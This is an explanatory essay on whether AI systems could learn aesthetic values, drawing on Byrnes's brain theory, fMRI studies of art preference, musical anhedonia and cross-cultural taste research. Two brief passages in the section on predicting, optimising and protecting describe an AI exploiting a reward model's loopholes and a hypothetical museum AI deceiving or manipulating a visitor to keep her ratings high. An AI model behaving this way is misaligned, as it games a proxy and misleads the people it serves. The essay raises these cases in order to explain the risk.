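# Whether AI systems can learn values that depend on human perception, such as aesthetic taste

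## What it means for the senses to produce a value

People value some things because of how their senses and brains respond to them. Examples include faces, melodies, landscapes, the taste of ripe fruit and much of what people call beauty. Whether an AI system can learn such values is a question about both machine learning and the brain, which produces the liking.

Suppose a museum visitor likes a small still life of apples more than anything else in the room. When a friend asks why, she mentions the colours, then admits that the next painting has much the same colours and doesn't move her. She can't explain her preference, but it is stable, and she would choose the same painting next week.

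A *perceptual evaluator* in her nervous system turned the sight of the canvas into liking. This is a process that takes in a percept (what the brain makes of the signals from the senses) and produces a degree of liking or disliking. It need not be a single organ or circuit, and the person may have no insight into how it works.

Someone who wanted to model her reaction from the outside would start with *features*, the measurable properties of a stimulus. Hand-written code can compute some of them, such as the average brightness of the canvas or how closely its left half mirrors its right. A neural network can learn others, many of which have no name. Such a network is a *general learner*, a system built to learn many kinds of function from data rather than one in particular. The same design can learn to sort X-rays or to score paintings, depending on the examples it gets. It can learn from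 the visitor even though she can't explain her reaction, because the training data contain only pictures and her ratings of them. A *reward model* is trained on human judgments, and people use its scores to rank or select another model's outputs, or to train that model.

The evaluator seems specialised and the learner is general, so it is not obvious that the learner can stand in for the evaluator. But according to one theory of the brain, something similar already happens inside the visitor's head.

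### The learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has developed this theory in a series of essays since 2022. He divides the brain into two subsystems according to how they get their abilities. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum and makes up more than nine-tenths of the brain by volume. On Byrnes's account, its outputs are close to random early in life and become useful only through learning. The genome supplies its learning algorithms and overall wiring, but not the content it learns. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth and follows rules that evolution has shaped, such as raising goosebumps in the cold or treating energy-rich food as good. It also sends the signals that the learning subsystem learns from. In reinforcement learning terms, where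 a system learns by trial and error from rewards, the steering subsystem contains the reward function.

Under this division, the genome cannot wire an innate reaction to a concept that the cortex will learn later, because nothing fixes in advance which neurons will represent that concept. No gene can link pleasure directly to still lifes, for example. Byrnes argues that this is why the steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. Visual signals go to the visual cortex and also to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that responds to a few innate cues such as looming shapes. He says that some aesthetic reactions, to possible habitats and mates, may also depend on inborn detectors. Such a detector could respond to some coarse property of a painting but could not identify it as a still life.

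Learned predictors can use learned knowledge, which inborn reflexes cannot. The simplest case in Byrnes's *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor* is a flinch. A golfer who is repeatedly hit in the face after hearing a warning shout will learn to flinch at the shout. The circuit that learns this receives *context* signals, which can carry almost any information in the brain, and a *supervisor* signal, which arrives with the blow. Learning strengthens the connections from context lines that tend to fire a fraction of a second before the supervisor, so the circuit's output comes early enough to protect the face. Because the context can include anything the cortex has learned, the flinch can come to depend on knowing that one is playing golf.

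Byrnes gives the name *thought assessors* to the predictors that matter for motivation. He places them mainly in the striatum and structures related to it, and supposes that there are hundreds or thousands, each trained on a different signal from the steering subsystem. One predicts tears, another goosebumps. A particularly important one predicts *valence*, the overall goodness or badness of whatever the person is currently thinking. With an apple, the loop would run like this:

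1. A child bites into an apple. Taste circuits in the brainstem detect sugar, and the steering subsystem emits a positive signal. This step requires no learning.
2. At the same moment the cortex represents the apple's shape, colour and smell, along with the thought of eating it. All of this activity reaches the thought assessors as context.
3. The valence assessor had predicted nothing in particular. The steering signal corrects it, and its connections from the active context lines change.
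4. On a later day the sight of an apple, or just the idea of fetching one, makes the assessor put out a positive guess before any sugar arrives.
5. No innate detector has fired yet, so the steering subsystem lets the guess stand as the actual valence, and the child keeps walking towards the kitchen.
6. With the next bite, the innate circuits override the guess. If the apple is sour, the gap between guess and signal is an error, and the assessor changes again.

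Much of the assessor's learning depends on the overrides. While the steering subsystem defers to the assessor, the assessor's output serves as its own target, so there is no error to learn from as long as the context stays the same. Innate signals occasionally supply the facts needed to correct the assessor.

Aleem, Correa-Herran and Grzywacz (2020), in *A Theoretical Framework for How We Learn Aesthetic Values*, take a similar loop all the way to art, without Byrnes's anatomy. They propose that aesthetic value simply is the brain's estimate of reward. A person who has learned that certain shapes and colours go with sweet, nourishing apples will make some of the same prediction in front of a painted apple, and that prediction is the liking. In their model a stimulus is a list of features *u*, the brain holds a list of weights *w*, and the predicted reward is *v = m(w·u)*, where *m* is the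 person's motivation, between 0 and 1. After each experience the weights change by

Δ*w* = *ε m* (*r** − *w·u*) *u*

where *r** is the reward that a fully motivated person would get and *ε* is a small step size. Take a single feature of strength 1, a reward of 1, a step of 0.1 and a starting weight of 0. After ten apples a fully motivated eater has a weight of about 0.65, while someone with half the motivation has reached only 0.40. They have met the same apples and now differ in taste. The simulations that Aleem and colleagues ran show this effect on a larger scale, and they also show groups drifting apart when their surroundings reward different things.

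But under this rule, if looking at painted apples brought no reward of its own, each attentive viewing would lower the weight, and the visitor's pleasure should fade. The account can therefore explain lasting pleasure in paintings only if pictures bring rewards themselves. These could be social rewards, which the model allows for. So far, only mathematical analysis and simulation support the account, and they show how taste could form but not whether it does form that way.

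If Byrnes is broadly right, part of the human brain is itself a general learner that models specialised evaluators. This suggests that an artificial network could do the same modelling without special machinery. But a thought assessor receives the signal it is trying to predict, over a whole lifetime, while an AI system gets ratings or choices, which are a late and noisy product of the entire brain. Other circuits can also override the assessor, whereas nothing corrects a reward model unless its developers collect new human judgments.

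### How much of this is established

Neuroscientists have not settled on Byrnes's picture, and many have never considered the question in his terms. The most direct support comes from *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review of recent cell-by-cell atlases of the mouse brain. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. This is roughly what we would expect if learning regions grow by copying a few standard modules while steering regions grow by adding custom parts. However, the review is not an independent test, because Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring the idea and helping during the writing. A count of cell types also cannot show that thought assessors exist. Even a sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the theory as "far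 from validated in its details".

The sharpest disagreement is over Byrnes's claim that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he expects connectionist modellers, who explain thought through networks that learn, to agree with him. He expects evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker to disagree, because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If the cortex had a built-in module for judging landscapes, for example, more of human taste would consist of specialised evaluators, and the brain would be a weaker precedent for a general learner that models those evaluators.

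Simple animals seem to have neurons specialised for evaluating sensations. *From perception to valence* describes a pair of neurons in the fruit fly that assign positive value to sweet taste. Even in taste, though, the value of a sensation depends on the animal's internal state and past experience as well as on the sensation's quality.

People may learn most of their aesthetic responses, even to smells, which seem so immediate. *Smell Is Emotion* reports that people mostly learn to like or dislike odours by association, so the same scent becomes pleasant if it comes with sweet food and repellent if it comes with rotten food. The review acknowledges that innate influences are hard to rule out. For vision, Aleem and colleagues treat preferences for symmetry, contrast and rounded contours as probably inborn and focus on how experience builds on them.

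Twin studies complicate this a little. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings of faces, scenes and abstract images from two samples of 1,547 and 1,231 twins. They measured how closely each person's ratings followed the average and how high the ratings were overall. Genetic differences explained 26% to 41% of the variation in all but one of these measures. The exception was how typical a person's taste in abstract images was, where they found no genetic influence. These figures cover only differences between people, so they don't show how much of the liking itself is innate. An inborn preference that everybody shared equally would contribute nothing to them. Genes could also act through learning, for instance by changing what a person finds rewarding.

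If human taste is largely learned, it is more plausible that a machine with a general ability to learn could acquire it, because a general learner produced much of it in people. But this also makes taste harder to learn, because it depends on each person's history and changes as that history continues.

### Predicting, optimising and protecting

"Learning a value" can mean several things, and the museum visitor helps to separate them.

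*Predicting* a judgment means guessing how she will respond to something she has not yet seen. A system trained on her ratings of two hundred paintings estimates her rating of the next one. Its estimates may be accurate for the wrong reasons. If the paintings she likes happen to hang in gilt frames, a model that relies on the frames will predict her ratings well as long as new paintings come from the same museum.

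*Optimising* for a judgment means using the prediction to decide what to make or choose. An image generator might produce a thousand pictures, keep those with the highest predicted rating and adjust itself to make more like them. This search favours any picture that the model overrates, so the generator may fill its images with gold frames that the visitor does not care for. Chen and Macosko point to a human parallel in refined sugar, which satisfies an evolved drive for nutritious food but supplies little nutrition. Byrnes thinks the problem is hard to avoid in principle, because the same search that finds clever solutions nobody thought of also finds loopholes.

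*Protecting* what a judgment is about means looking after the thing valued and the person's relation to it. Suppose an AI runs the museum and predicts the visitor's ratings perfectly. It could let the canvas decay and show her a flawless copy, or expose her to whatever would make her easier to please, and her ratings might never fall. Whether she has lost anything depends on whether she values the original, the experience or the freedom to develop her own taste, which her ratings of pictures don't show. The system would also need a reason to act on that information. Byrnes observes that people who lack the usual social instincts can answer questions about honour correctly without being moved by it.

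Developers already train image generators using scores from reward models that have learned from people's choices between pictures, so predictions of taste shape what these systems produce. Chen and Macosko describe the equivalent practice for language models, in which developers infer a reward model from human preferences and use it to adjust a network that has already learned most of what it knows.

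The question also comes up in arguments about the risks of more capable AI. Some of these rest on *complexity of value*, the thesis that nobody can compress human values into a few simple rules. Byrnes's argument starts from the reward function. He argues that a brain-like AI would not have the drives behind aesthetics and awe by default, because intelligence does not require them. Someone would have to find out how they work and build them in. An AI without these drives could still have an accurate model of them, much as the visitor's striatum, on his account, models signals that arise in her brainstem. Her brainstem can override that model when it is wrong, but an AI that acted on its own model of her taste would need some other source of correction.

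## How the brain turns a percept into a judgment of beauty

Byrnes's theory holds that parts of the brain learn to predict value, but it does not specify which properties of a painting they would use. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the brain breaks a picture down into features, gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The paper tests this idea against people's ratings of paintings and their brain activity.

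### A weighted sum of features

Over four days, six volunteers each saw 1,000 paintings, none of them twice, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracked their brain activity through small changes in blood flow. Each painting stayed on the screen for three seconds, and the volunteer then had three seconds to rate it from 0 (not at all) to 3 (very much). The numbers' positions changed from trial to trial so that no thumb movement always meant the same rating. Most of the paintings came from four WikiArt categories: Impressionism, Cubism, abstract art and colour fields.

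The *linear feature summation model* describes each painting by two kinds of features. Computer code extracts the low-level ones, such as average saturation, blur, and the hue and size of the largest segment. The main high-level features are concreteness (how far the picture is from abstract), dynamics (still or in motion), colour temperature and emotional tone. Code can't easily compute these, so thirteen people with experience of art rated every painting on them, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Emotional tone differs from liking, since someone can love a painting as bleak as Munch's *The Scream*. The researchers cut 83 candidate features to 18 by dropping low-level ones that were redundant or did not help predict more than one person's ratings.

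The predicted liking *v* is then

*v* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

where each *f* is the painting's score on one feature, each *w* is the weight that a particular person gives to that feature, and *w*₀ is the person's baseline. The feature scores belong to the painting and are the same for everybody. The weights belong to the person and are the same for every painting, so they amount to a description of that person's taste.

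Suppose a painting is a vivid abstract full of diagonal strokes, and the average painting scores 0 on every feature. Suppose also that the model has learned how much weight two people, Anna and Ben, give each feature from their earlier ratings.

| Feature | Painting's score | Anna's weight | Anna's share | Ben's weight | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
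| Saturation | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Concreteness | −1 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dynamics | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| **Predicted rating** | | | **1.3** | | **2.7** |

Anna and Ben agree about colour, and most of the gap between their predicted ratings comes from concreteness. If the painter had used the same colours and strokes to paint a recognisable harbour, with a concreteness score of 1, Anna's predicted rating would rise to 2.5 and Ben's would fall to 1.9. The model can also explain why the museum visitor loves one still life and is unmoved by another in the same colours, as long as the two paintings differ on some other feature that matters to her.

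Because the weights in this model are fixed, extra saturation adds the same amount to Anna's rating whether the picture is a portrait or a colour field. To let one feature's effect depend on another, the researchers added the products of pairs of features to the model, but this improved its predictions of the ratings only modestly.

The sum has much the same form as the predicted reward in Aleem and colleagues' model. They showed in simulations how experience could produce the weights, whereas Iigaya and colleagues estimated weights from real ratings and left open how people acquire them.

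The researchers also tried a general learner, a standard neural network that had learned to name the objects in photographs. They kept the layers that analyse the image and trained only the last few on average ratings of the paintings. They did not give the network a list of features, yet they could read average saturation best from its early layers, and concreteness and dynamics best from its deep ones. Colour temperature, which they had classed as high-level, behaved like a low-level feature. Unlike the first model, the network does not need human judges to say how abstract or dynamic a painting is. It still had to learn what people like from human ratings, as Zhang and Kreiman point out in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the group's earlier work.

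### How well the models predict individuals

Both models predicted the ratings of all six people better than chance. Iigaya and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of paintings they had not used to fit the model. They plot this correlation for each person, but in the text they discuss only whether it beats chance. That is a low bar, because with 1,000 ratings per person, a correlation of about 0.1 would pass their test (p < 0.001) while accounting for only 1% of the variation in the ratings.

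The network did about as well as the feature model, even though the feature model had separate weights for each person and the network, because it had learned from average ratings, gave each painting one score for everybody. Much of what the models capture may therefore be preferences that people share.

An earlier paper by the group, *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration over hierarchically structured visual features* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2020), reports similar results. The researchers collected ratings from seven people in the laboratory, who each judged 1,001 paintings, and from 1,359 people online, who each judged about 60. Weights on visual features, fitted to the online group's ratings, also predicted the laboratory group's ratings. The researchers grouped the online raters by their weights and found three clusters. The largest (78% of raters) seemed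 to prefer scenery and Impressionism. Another 15% leaned towards abstract art and colour fields, and 7% towards dynamic pictures such as Cubist ones.

In the same study, a model trained on ratings of photographs could predict how other people rated paintings, using only low-level features. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* extends the approach to film. Its models, built from simple visual features, tracked viewers' moment-to-moment ratings of beauty and generalized from one film to another.

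John O'Doherty, the neuroscientist whose laboratory ran the painting studies, says in Caltech's *Computers Predict People's Tastes in Art* that the models leave some aspects of each person's preferences unexplained. He suggests that these may depend on the painting's meaning or the viewer's past. For example, Anna might like a harbour scene because she grew up beside a harbour, which no measurement of the canvas would reveal.

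It is also hard to say how much better a model could do. Since nobody in the scanner rated a painting twice, the researchers could not estimate the *noise ceiling*, the best score any model could reach given how reliable the ratings are. When the model does badly for one person, it may lack a feature that matters to her, or her ratings may be inconsistent.

### The path through the brain

Iigaya and colleagues investigated whether the brain computes anything like this sum. They looked for voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides the brain, whose activity rose and fell with particular features across paintings.

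Signals from the eyes first reach the early visual areas at the back of the brain. Activity there mostly followed low-level features, while a growing share of voxels further along the visual pathways followed high-level ones. The early areas corresponded best to the network's early layers, and the later areas to its deeper layers. This correspondence disappeared when the researchers used a network with random weights, so it depends on what the network has learned and not only on its layered design.

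The next two regions, the posterior parietal cortex (towards the top and back of the head) and the lateral prefrontal cortex (on the outer side of the frontal lobes), represented low-level and high-level features to a similar degree, with no such gradient. We would expect this of regions that combine features. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, represented liking itself most strongly in all six people. This result held after the researchers controlled for reaction time and each rating's distance from the average, which they used as rough measures of attention and memorability.

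The evidence linking the features to liking is more indirect. The researchers statistically removed the feature and value signals and examined the remaining fluctuations. While a painting was on the screen, many of the parietal and lateral prefrontal voxels that carried features fluctuated together with the value region, but feature voxels in visual cortex hardly did. The pattern was quite different in the intervals between paintings.

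This fits a route in which the visual cortex passes features to the parietal and lateral prefrontal regions, which pass them to the medial prefrontal cortex. However, correlated fluctuations don't show the direction of influence, which could also run from value to features. The scans also can't show whether the medial prefrontal cortex works out the value or receives it from deeper structures such as the striatum, where Byrnes places most of his thought assessors.

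The six volunteers were all women, none had a degree in art, and all visited museums less than once a month. The researchers defend the small number by pointing out that each person supplied enough data for a separate analysis, so they in effect ran the experiment six times. A pattern that recurs in every brain is unlikely to be due to chance. This is a good argument for the broad layout, but not for conclusions about how people differ, and the features that appeared in parietal and prefrontal cortex varied considerably among the six. In one person, a second method of analysis also found a less clear progression from low-level to high-level features.

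Liang, Zhuang and colleagues used more people and fewer pictures in *Latent neural architecture organizing shared aesthetic evaluations of visual artworks*. Members of the team explain in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Science uncovers how the brain interprets artistic beauty* (2026) that they scanned 34 volunteers who looked at 96 traditional Chinese paintings and rated them afterwards. Using a method from recommendation engines, they found two dimensions behind the ratings. One ran from figures to landscapes and the other from the most disliked to the most liked paintings. Activity in the visual pathways predicted a painting's place on the first dimension, while activity in the medial prefrontal cortex and deeper reward regions predicted its place on the second.

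The conference poster *Neural decoding of dual principal gradients in the behavioral appreciation of visual art* (Liang, 2023) reports correlations of 0.81 for content and 0.72 for appeal, also from 34 participants. These figures are not comparable with the accuracy of a model given only the picture, because the decoder starts from brain activity. The decoder also estimates how much the group likes a painting, not how much one viewer does.

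The newer study therefore supports the last stage of the proposed path in a larger group. It also found that the brains of people with more expertise in visual art represented the two dimensions differently, especially in a network active during imagination and self-reflection. The researchers suggest that training changes how the brain represents beauty. A comparison between people can't establish this, because those whose brains already worked differently may have been more likely to take up art.

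### Emotional information in visual cortex

Other experiments suggest that visual cortex already carries information about whether a sight is good or bad. This differs from the account so far, in which visual cortex supplies features and the evaluation comes later.

Abdel-Ghaffar, Huth and colleagues (2024), in *Occipital-temporal cortical tuning to semantic and affective features of natural images*, scanned six people while they looked at 1,620 emotionally varied images for one second each. Independent raters labelled what each image showed, and the participants judged how positive or negative it was and how strongly it aroused them. The researchers then modelled the activity of each voxel in the occipital-temporal cortex, a part of the visual system with areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. On images not used for fitting, a model with both content and emotion predicted activity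 better than a model with emotion alone in all six people, and better than a model with content alone in four of them. Emotion mattered more for pictures of people and animals than for pictures of inanimate things.

The same activity contained information about how to act. A separate group of people chose a fitting response to each image, such as retreating from a snarling dog. The researchers summarised the voxels' tuning in twenty components, which accounted for 40% of the variation in the choices. Components taken directly from the image labels accounted for less.

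Tor Wager, a neuroscientist who worked on the emotion-recognition network EmoNet, concludes that the brain responds to emotional content "very early on". The University of Colorado's *Computer system knows how you feel* (2019) describes the evidence. Eighteen people viewed 112 images in a scanner, and even a brief look at a picture of a face or object set off emotion-related activity in their visual cortex, with different patterns for different emotions.

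*The Visual Brain Is Tuned to Having Feelings About the World* makes the bolder claim that people perceive some feelings directly from colours and shapes. It describes a model that learned from nearly 8,000 photographs to predict whether a picture feels pleasant from its colour and composition, without recognising objects. The model did even better on abstract paintings than on photographs. Its predictions for photographs also matched people's feelings more closely when people saw the photographs upside down for a tenth of a second, with little chance to work out the content. In fMRI scans, the model's predictions corresponded almost exclusively to activity in visual regions.

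Iigaya and colleagues offer a more modest interpretation of value signals in sensory areas. If people tend to like saturated colours, any area that encodes saturation will also appear to encode liking. Such an area would encode features that contribute to value, but not value itself. In their data, a value signal remained in the medial prefrontal cortex after they accounted for these features.

The colour-and-composition model is especially open to this reading, because its inputs are properties that visual areas respond to anyway. The results of Abdel-Ghaffar and colleagues are harder to explain this way, since emotion improved their predictions beyond what the content labels achieved. But those labels covered only broad categories, and a finer description of the images might have accounted for some of that improvement.

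Another possible explanation is that structures such as the amygdala, which helps process emotion, evaluate a picture and then send signals back to visual cortex, so that activity there reflects an evaluation made elsewhere. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks Trained to Recognize Visual Objects* describes this feedback hypothesis and also reports emotion-selective responses in networks trained only to recognise objects. These networks have no amygdala, so such responses can arise without feedback from one, although feedback may still contribute to them in people.

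*Less is more* found that people gave higher ratings to images that produced less activity in visual cortex, from the first visual area to regions specialised for faces and places. The proposed explanation is that the brain favours images that take little energy to process. If so, liking would depend on how much energy visual cortex uses, as well as on the features it passes on.

These accounts differ on where evaluation begins, but in all of them ordinary visual processing contains much of the information needed to predict liking. This helps explain why a network trained to recognise objects is a useful starting point for a model of taste.

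### Whether beauty has an evaluator of its own

The volunteers in the scanner rated how much they liked paintings, which may not be the same as how beautiful they found them. Immanuel Kant and other eighteenth-century philosophers held that a true judgment of beauty is *disinterested*, meaning it does not depend on any prospect of personal advantage. If they were right, the pleasure of a painting would differ in kind from that of a meal, and the brain might use separate systems to evaluate them.

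Semir Zeki, a neurobiologist at University College London, is the best-known advocate of the idea that beautiful things produce a common response in the brain. The main evidence is that most fMRI brain-scan studies in which people judged beauty found increased activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that overlaps with the medial prefrontal area discussed earlier. Some researchers have proposed that part of this region is dedicated to beauty.

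In *The Nature of Beauty*, Skov and Nadal (2021) reviewed 18 of these studies and rejected that conclusion. They cite meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, showing that the same region responds during many kinds of pleasant evaluation. Activity there during a beauty judgment is therefore not evidence that the region is specific to beauty.

Skov and Nadal argue that beauty depends on ordinary pleasure. In one of their studies, people rated photographs of interiors for pleasure and beauty, and pleasure accounted for 58% of the variation in beauty ratings. Drug experiments test the link more directly. Naltrexone, which blocks some of the brain's opioid receptors, reduced heterosexual men's liking for very attractive female faces and, in another experiment, reduced people's pleasure in music. These experiments didn't measure beauty, but Skov and Nadal also cite work by Aenne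 Brielmann and Denis Pelli, who found that people with a reduced ability to feel pleasure were less likely to experience images as beautiful.

Skov and Nadal distinguish between finding something beautiful and liking it. They think people call something beautiful when it gives them especially intense pleasure and matches what they have learned to count as beautiful. In one of their experiments, participants judged paintings while holding other images in memory. They were slower and made more mistakes on the memory task when judging beauty than when judging liking, which suggests that judging beauty takes more thought. On this view, the distinctive part of a beauty judgment is a learned concept, which would vary with culture and education.

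The scans are limited evidence for either side. Each voxel contains so many neurons that two separate groups of cells, one for beauty and one for food, could sit side by side and look like a single region, so overlap can't prove that the mechanism is the same. Skov and Nadal acknowledge that nobody can yet model the circuitry of beauty judgments in detail, and call for brain-scan experiments that directly compare beauty with liking or attractiveness.

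Larger collections of studies do not reveal a single centre either. *Toward Model Building for Visual Aesthetic Perception* (Liu, Lughofer and Zeng, 2017) describes an analysis of 47 fMRI experiments that found 27 regions consistently active when people appreciated visual art. Many of these regions are probably involved more in seeing faces and scenes than in valuing them. Dislike has been studied much less. *Neural correlates of negative aesthetic evaluations in visual art* pooled data from 278 people and found no sign of the expected evaluation system. That system did appear in a comparison set of 2,555 people who had viewed other kinds of unpleasant pictures, so the smaller analysis may have had too little data to detect it.

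On balance, the evidence favours Skov and Nadal. People clearly have a perceptual system that evaluates paintings, but nobody has shown that the last step of that evaluation happens in a part of the brain used only for beauty.

### Musical anhedonia as a test

Some people hear music normally and enjoy other things, such as food and sex, but get little pleasure from music. This condition, *specific musical anhedonia*, is a useful test of the two views of beauty because they make different predictions about it.

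If Skov and Nadal are right that the pleasure of beauty comes from the general reward system, a fault in that system should also reduce the pleasure of food and sex. A loss of pleasure only in music would have to arise earlier, where the auditory system passes information to the reward system. If the brain instead has one evaluator for all beauty, a fault in it should reduce the pleasure of paintings as well as music, but would not affect the pleasure of food and sex.

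The brain evidence mostly concerns the connection between hearing and reward. *Music Enjoyment in Hearing Loss* describes how music normally reaches the general reward system, with listeners' brains releasing dopamine in the striatum at emotional peaks. *Music Therapy for Reduction of Anhedonia* summarises findings that people with musical anhedonia have unusually low activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, while they listen. Their nucleus accumbens is also more weakly coupled with the right superior temporal gyrus, which processes sound.

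*White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* examines the brain wiring of BW, a person with severe musical anhedonia. The tract between BW's left auditory cortex and left nucleus accumbens had a lower volume than in comparison subjects, but higher fractional anisotropy. Fractional anisotropy measures how strongly water in the tissue diffuses in one direction, and researchers often use it as a sign of well-organised fibres. Within the comparison group, differences in this wiring also correlated with how rewarding people found music.

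Together these findings make a faulty connection plausible, but the weaker coupling was on the right side of the brain, while BW's unusual wiring was on the left. The two measures of that wiring also do not both suggest a weaker link. Cause and effect are uncertain too, because a lifetime of indifference to music could alter the connection. *The pleasurable urge to move to music is unchanged in people with musical anhedonia* notes that researchers have not agreed on which brain areas are responsible, though some now treat the condition as a disorder of connectivity.

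That paper also found that people with musical anhedonia, who get little enjoyment from music, still feel the urge to move to it. In an earlier brain-scanning study, the same laboratory linked pleasure in rhythmic music mainly to reward areas such as the nucleus accumbens, and the urge to move mainly to motor areas. Someone who judged a listener's pleasure only by foot-tapping could therefore easily overestimate it.

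The paper infers that people have distinct hedonic responses for different sources of pleasure. This could mean several separate reward systems, or a single system with separate inputs from each sense. Either would allow someone to get no pleasure from music but still enjoy food. It would be more informative to know whether people with musical anhedonia enjoy paintings as much as others do. If they do, the brain probably doesn't have a single evaluator for everything beautiful, though it could still have either one reward system or several.

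A listener with musical anhedonia may pass every hearing test and take ordinary pleasure in food, so a model of their taste could not infer from either fact how little they enjoy music. It would have to learn that from their responses to music.

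## How much taste is shared across species, cultures and people

Two people with normal hearing can respond differently to the same song. Musical anhedonia, in which a person gets little or no pleasure from music, is the extreme case. A model that has learned from other people's judgments can predict a new person's judgments only as far as their tastes agree. How widely a taste is shared is also some evidence of how arbitrary it is, since a preference that people share with frogs is unlikely to come from fashion.

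### Preferences for animal sounds

Darwin suspected that some animals find much the same things beautiful as people do. James, Woolley and colleagues (2026), in *Humans share acoustic preferences with other animals*, tested this idea with an online game. The 4,196 players heard 110 pairs of sounds from 16 species of mammals, birds, frogs and insects, and chose the sound they liked more in each pair. Earlier experiments had established which sound in each pair the animals preferred. For example, a female túngara frog picks a call with an added flourish over a plain one about 84% of the time.

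Across all pairs, the players matched the animals' preferences 54.0% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Agreement rose to 56.4% for pairs in which the animals favoured one sound by at least two to one, and to 59.5% at three to one. Players also answered about 51 milliseconds faster when they chose the animals' favourite.

This effect is small, but players who saw the same pair twice made the same choice only 63% of the time. If each player has a favourite in every pair and always picks it with the same probability, that probability is about 75%. A player who shared all the animals' favourites would therefore pick them only about 75% of the time. The 56% agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance (50%) to that level.

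People and animals both tended to prefer lower-pitched frog calls and sounds with trills, clicks or "chucks". Both also preferred the ancestral chirps of crickets to a recently evolved purr. But people, unlike zebra finches, preferred the songs of male finches that had grown up without a tutor. No single acoustic feature predicted both human and animal choices across all the sounds, so a model of their shared preferences would probably need to combine several features.

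One explanation for the agreement is that animals have inherited similar sensory systems, which some sounds stimulate more strongly than others. Michael Ryan, one of the researchers, says in the University of Texas at Austin's *Which Mating Call to Choose?* that "a neuron is a neuron, whichever animal you find it in". He and his colleagues had already found that frog-eating bats and blood-sucking flies prefer complex frog calls too. The bats and flies are not looking for a frog to mate with, though they may prefer complex calls only because those are easier to locate.

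The biologist Ronald Fisher proposed a process that could instead make preferences arbitrary. Suppose some females happen to like long tails. Long-tailed males then father more offspring, who inherit both the long tail and the taste for it, so the two spread together. Almost any preference could spread this way, and an unrelated species would have no reason to share it. Agreement above chance therefore suggests that mating preferences are not wholly arbitrary, though Fisher's process could still exaggerate a preference that began as a sensory bias. James and colleagues also mention adaptive pressures, which lead animals to prefer certain signals because choosing them brings some benefit.

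### Agreement between cultures

*Visual and Auditory Aesthetic Preferences Across Cultures* (Lee, Van Geert and colleagues, 2025) reports 401,403 ratings from 4,835 people in ten countries. Participants rated very simple stimuli, namely rectangles, curved lines, pairs of colours, and pairs of tones played either together (harmony) or in succession (melody). A computer chose each stimulus at random from a continuous range, so the researchers did not have to guess which shapes or intervals would matter.

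Some preferences were widespread. People tended to like squares more than elongated rectangles, and wide rectangles more than tall ones. They liked bluish colours and disliked dark sandy ones. Other preferences depended on the country. Japanese participants favoured straight lines, but French participants liked them less than any other type of line. Most groups disliked the tritone, a harmony of two notes six semitones apart, but Mexican participants did not particularly mind it. Preferences for melodies varied most between countries.

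Agreement between cultures does not prove that a preference is innate. Everyone in this study used the internet, and many had probably grown up with some of the same images and music. South Korean participants had an additional preference for rectangles with proportions of 4:3 and 3:2, which are common in screens and photographs.

Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, warns that even very reliable preferences can come from shared exposure. In one study she reviews, both adults and four-year-olds spontaneously attended to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them. She also describes a theory that people like a colour because they like the things they associate with it, such as clear skies and clean water for blue. People's feelings about such objects predicted their colour preferences well, and experimenters could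 change those preferences by showing people pleasant or unpleasant objects of a given colour. Among the Himba of Namibia, however, feelings about associated objects did not predict colour preferences. If the theory is right for other populations, a liking for blue could be nearly universal and still learned, because people everywhere see blue skies.

This account is similar to Aleem and colleagues' model, in which features gain value when they accompany rewards. Such learning would have to start early, because children already show cultural differences in aesthetic values by preschool age, according to *Stochasticity, Nonlinear Value Functions, and Update Rules in Learning Aesthetic Biases*.

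### Infants and twins

Infants have had less time than adults to absorb a culture. In *Chromatic and spatial image statistics predict infants’ visual preferences*, McAdams, Chambers and colleagues (2023) showed Van Gogh landscapes to 24 infants aged 18 to 40 weeks and to 20 adults. Each participant saw ten of the 40 paintings, in every possible pair. The researchers timed how long the infants looked at each painting and asked the adults to tap the one they found more pleasant.

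Infants tended to look longer at the paintings that adults preferred. The correlation was 0.35, so one measure accounts for about an eighth of the variation in the other. The researchers then tried to predict both measures from image statistics, such as the variation in brightness across a canvas and the number of edges. A method that discarded overlapping statistics accounted for just under half of the variation in each group, while one that kept them accounted for 70.5% of the variation in infants' looking and 63.4% of the variation in adults' choices. Both groups favoured paintings with large differences in brightness and saturation, but they differed in other respects. Adults liked paintings with more green, for instance, while the amount of green made no clear difference to the infants.

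The higher percentages probably exaggerate how well the statistics would predict responses to new paintings. When the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the 40 paintings, the second method accounted for 24% of the variation on average, and it accounted for about half in the most extreme of 10,000 shuffles. The real results were well above that average, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the fit comes from using many statistics on few paintings. Infants may also look at something because it is new or easy to see, not because they like it. An earlier study with only eight portraits and eight landscapes found no relationship between infants' looking and adults' preferences. These results suggest that some of adult taste, though probably a modest part, develops from early visual biases.

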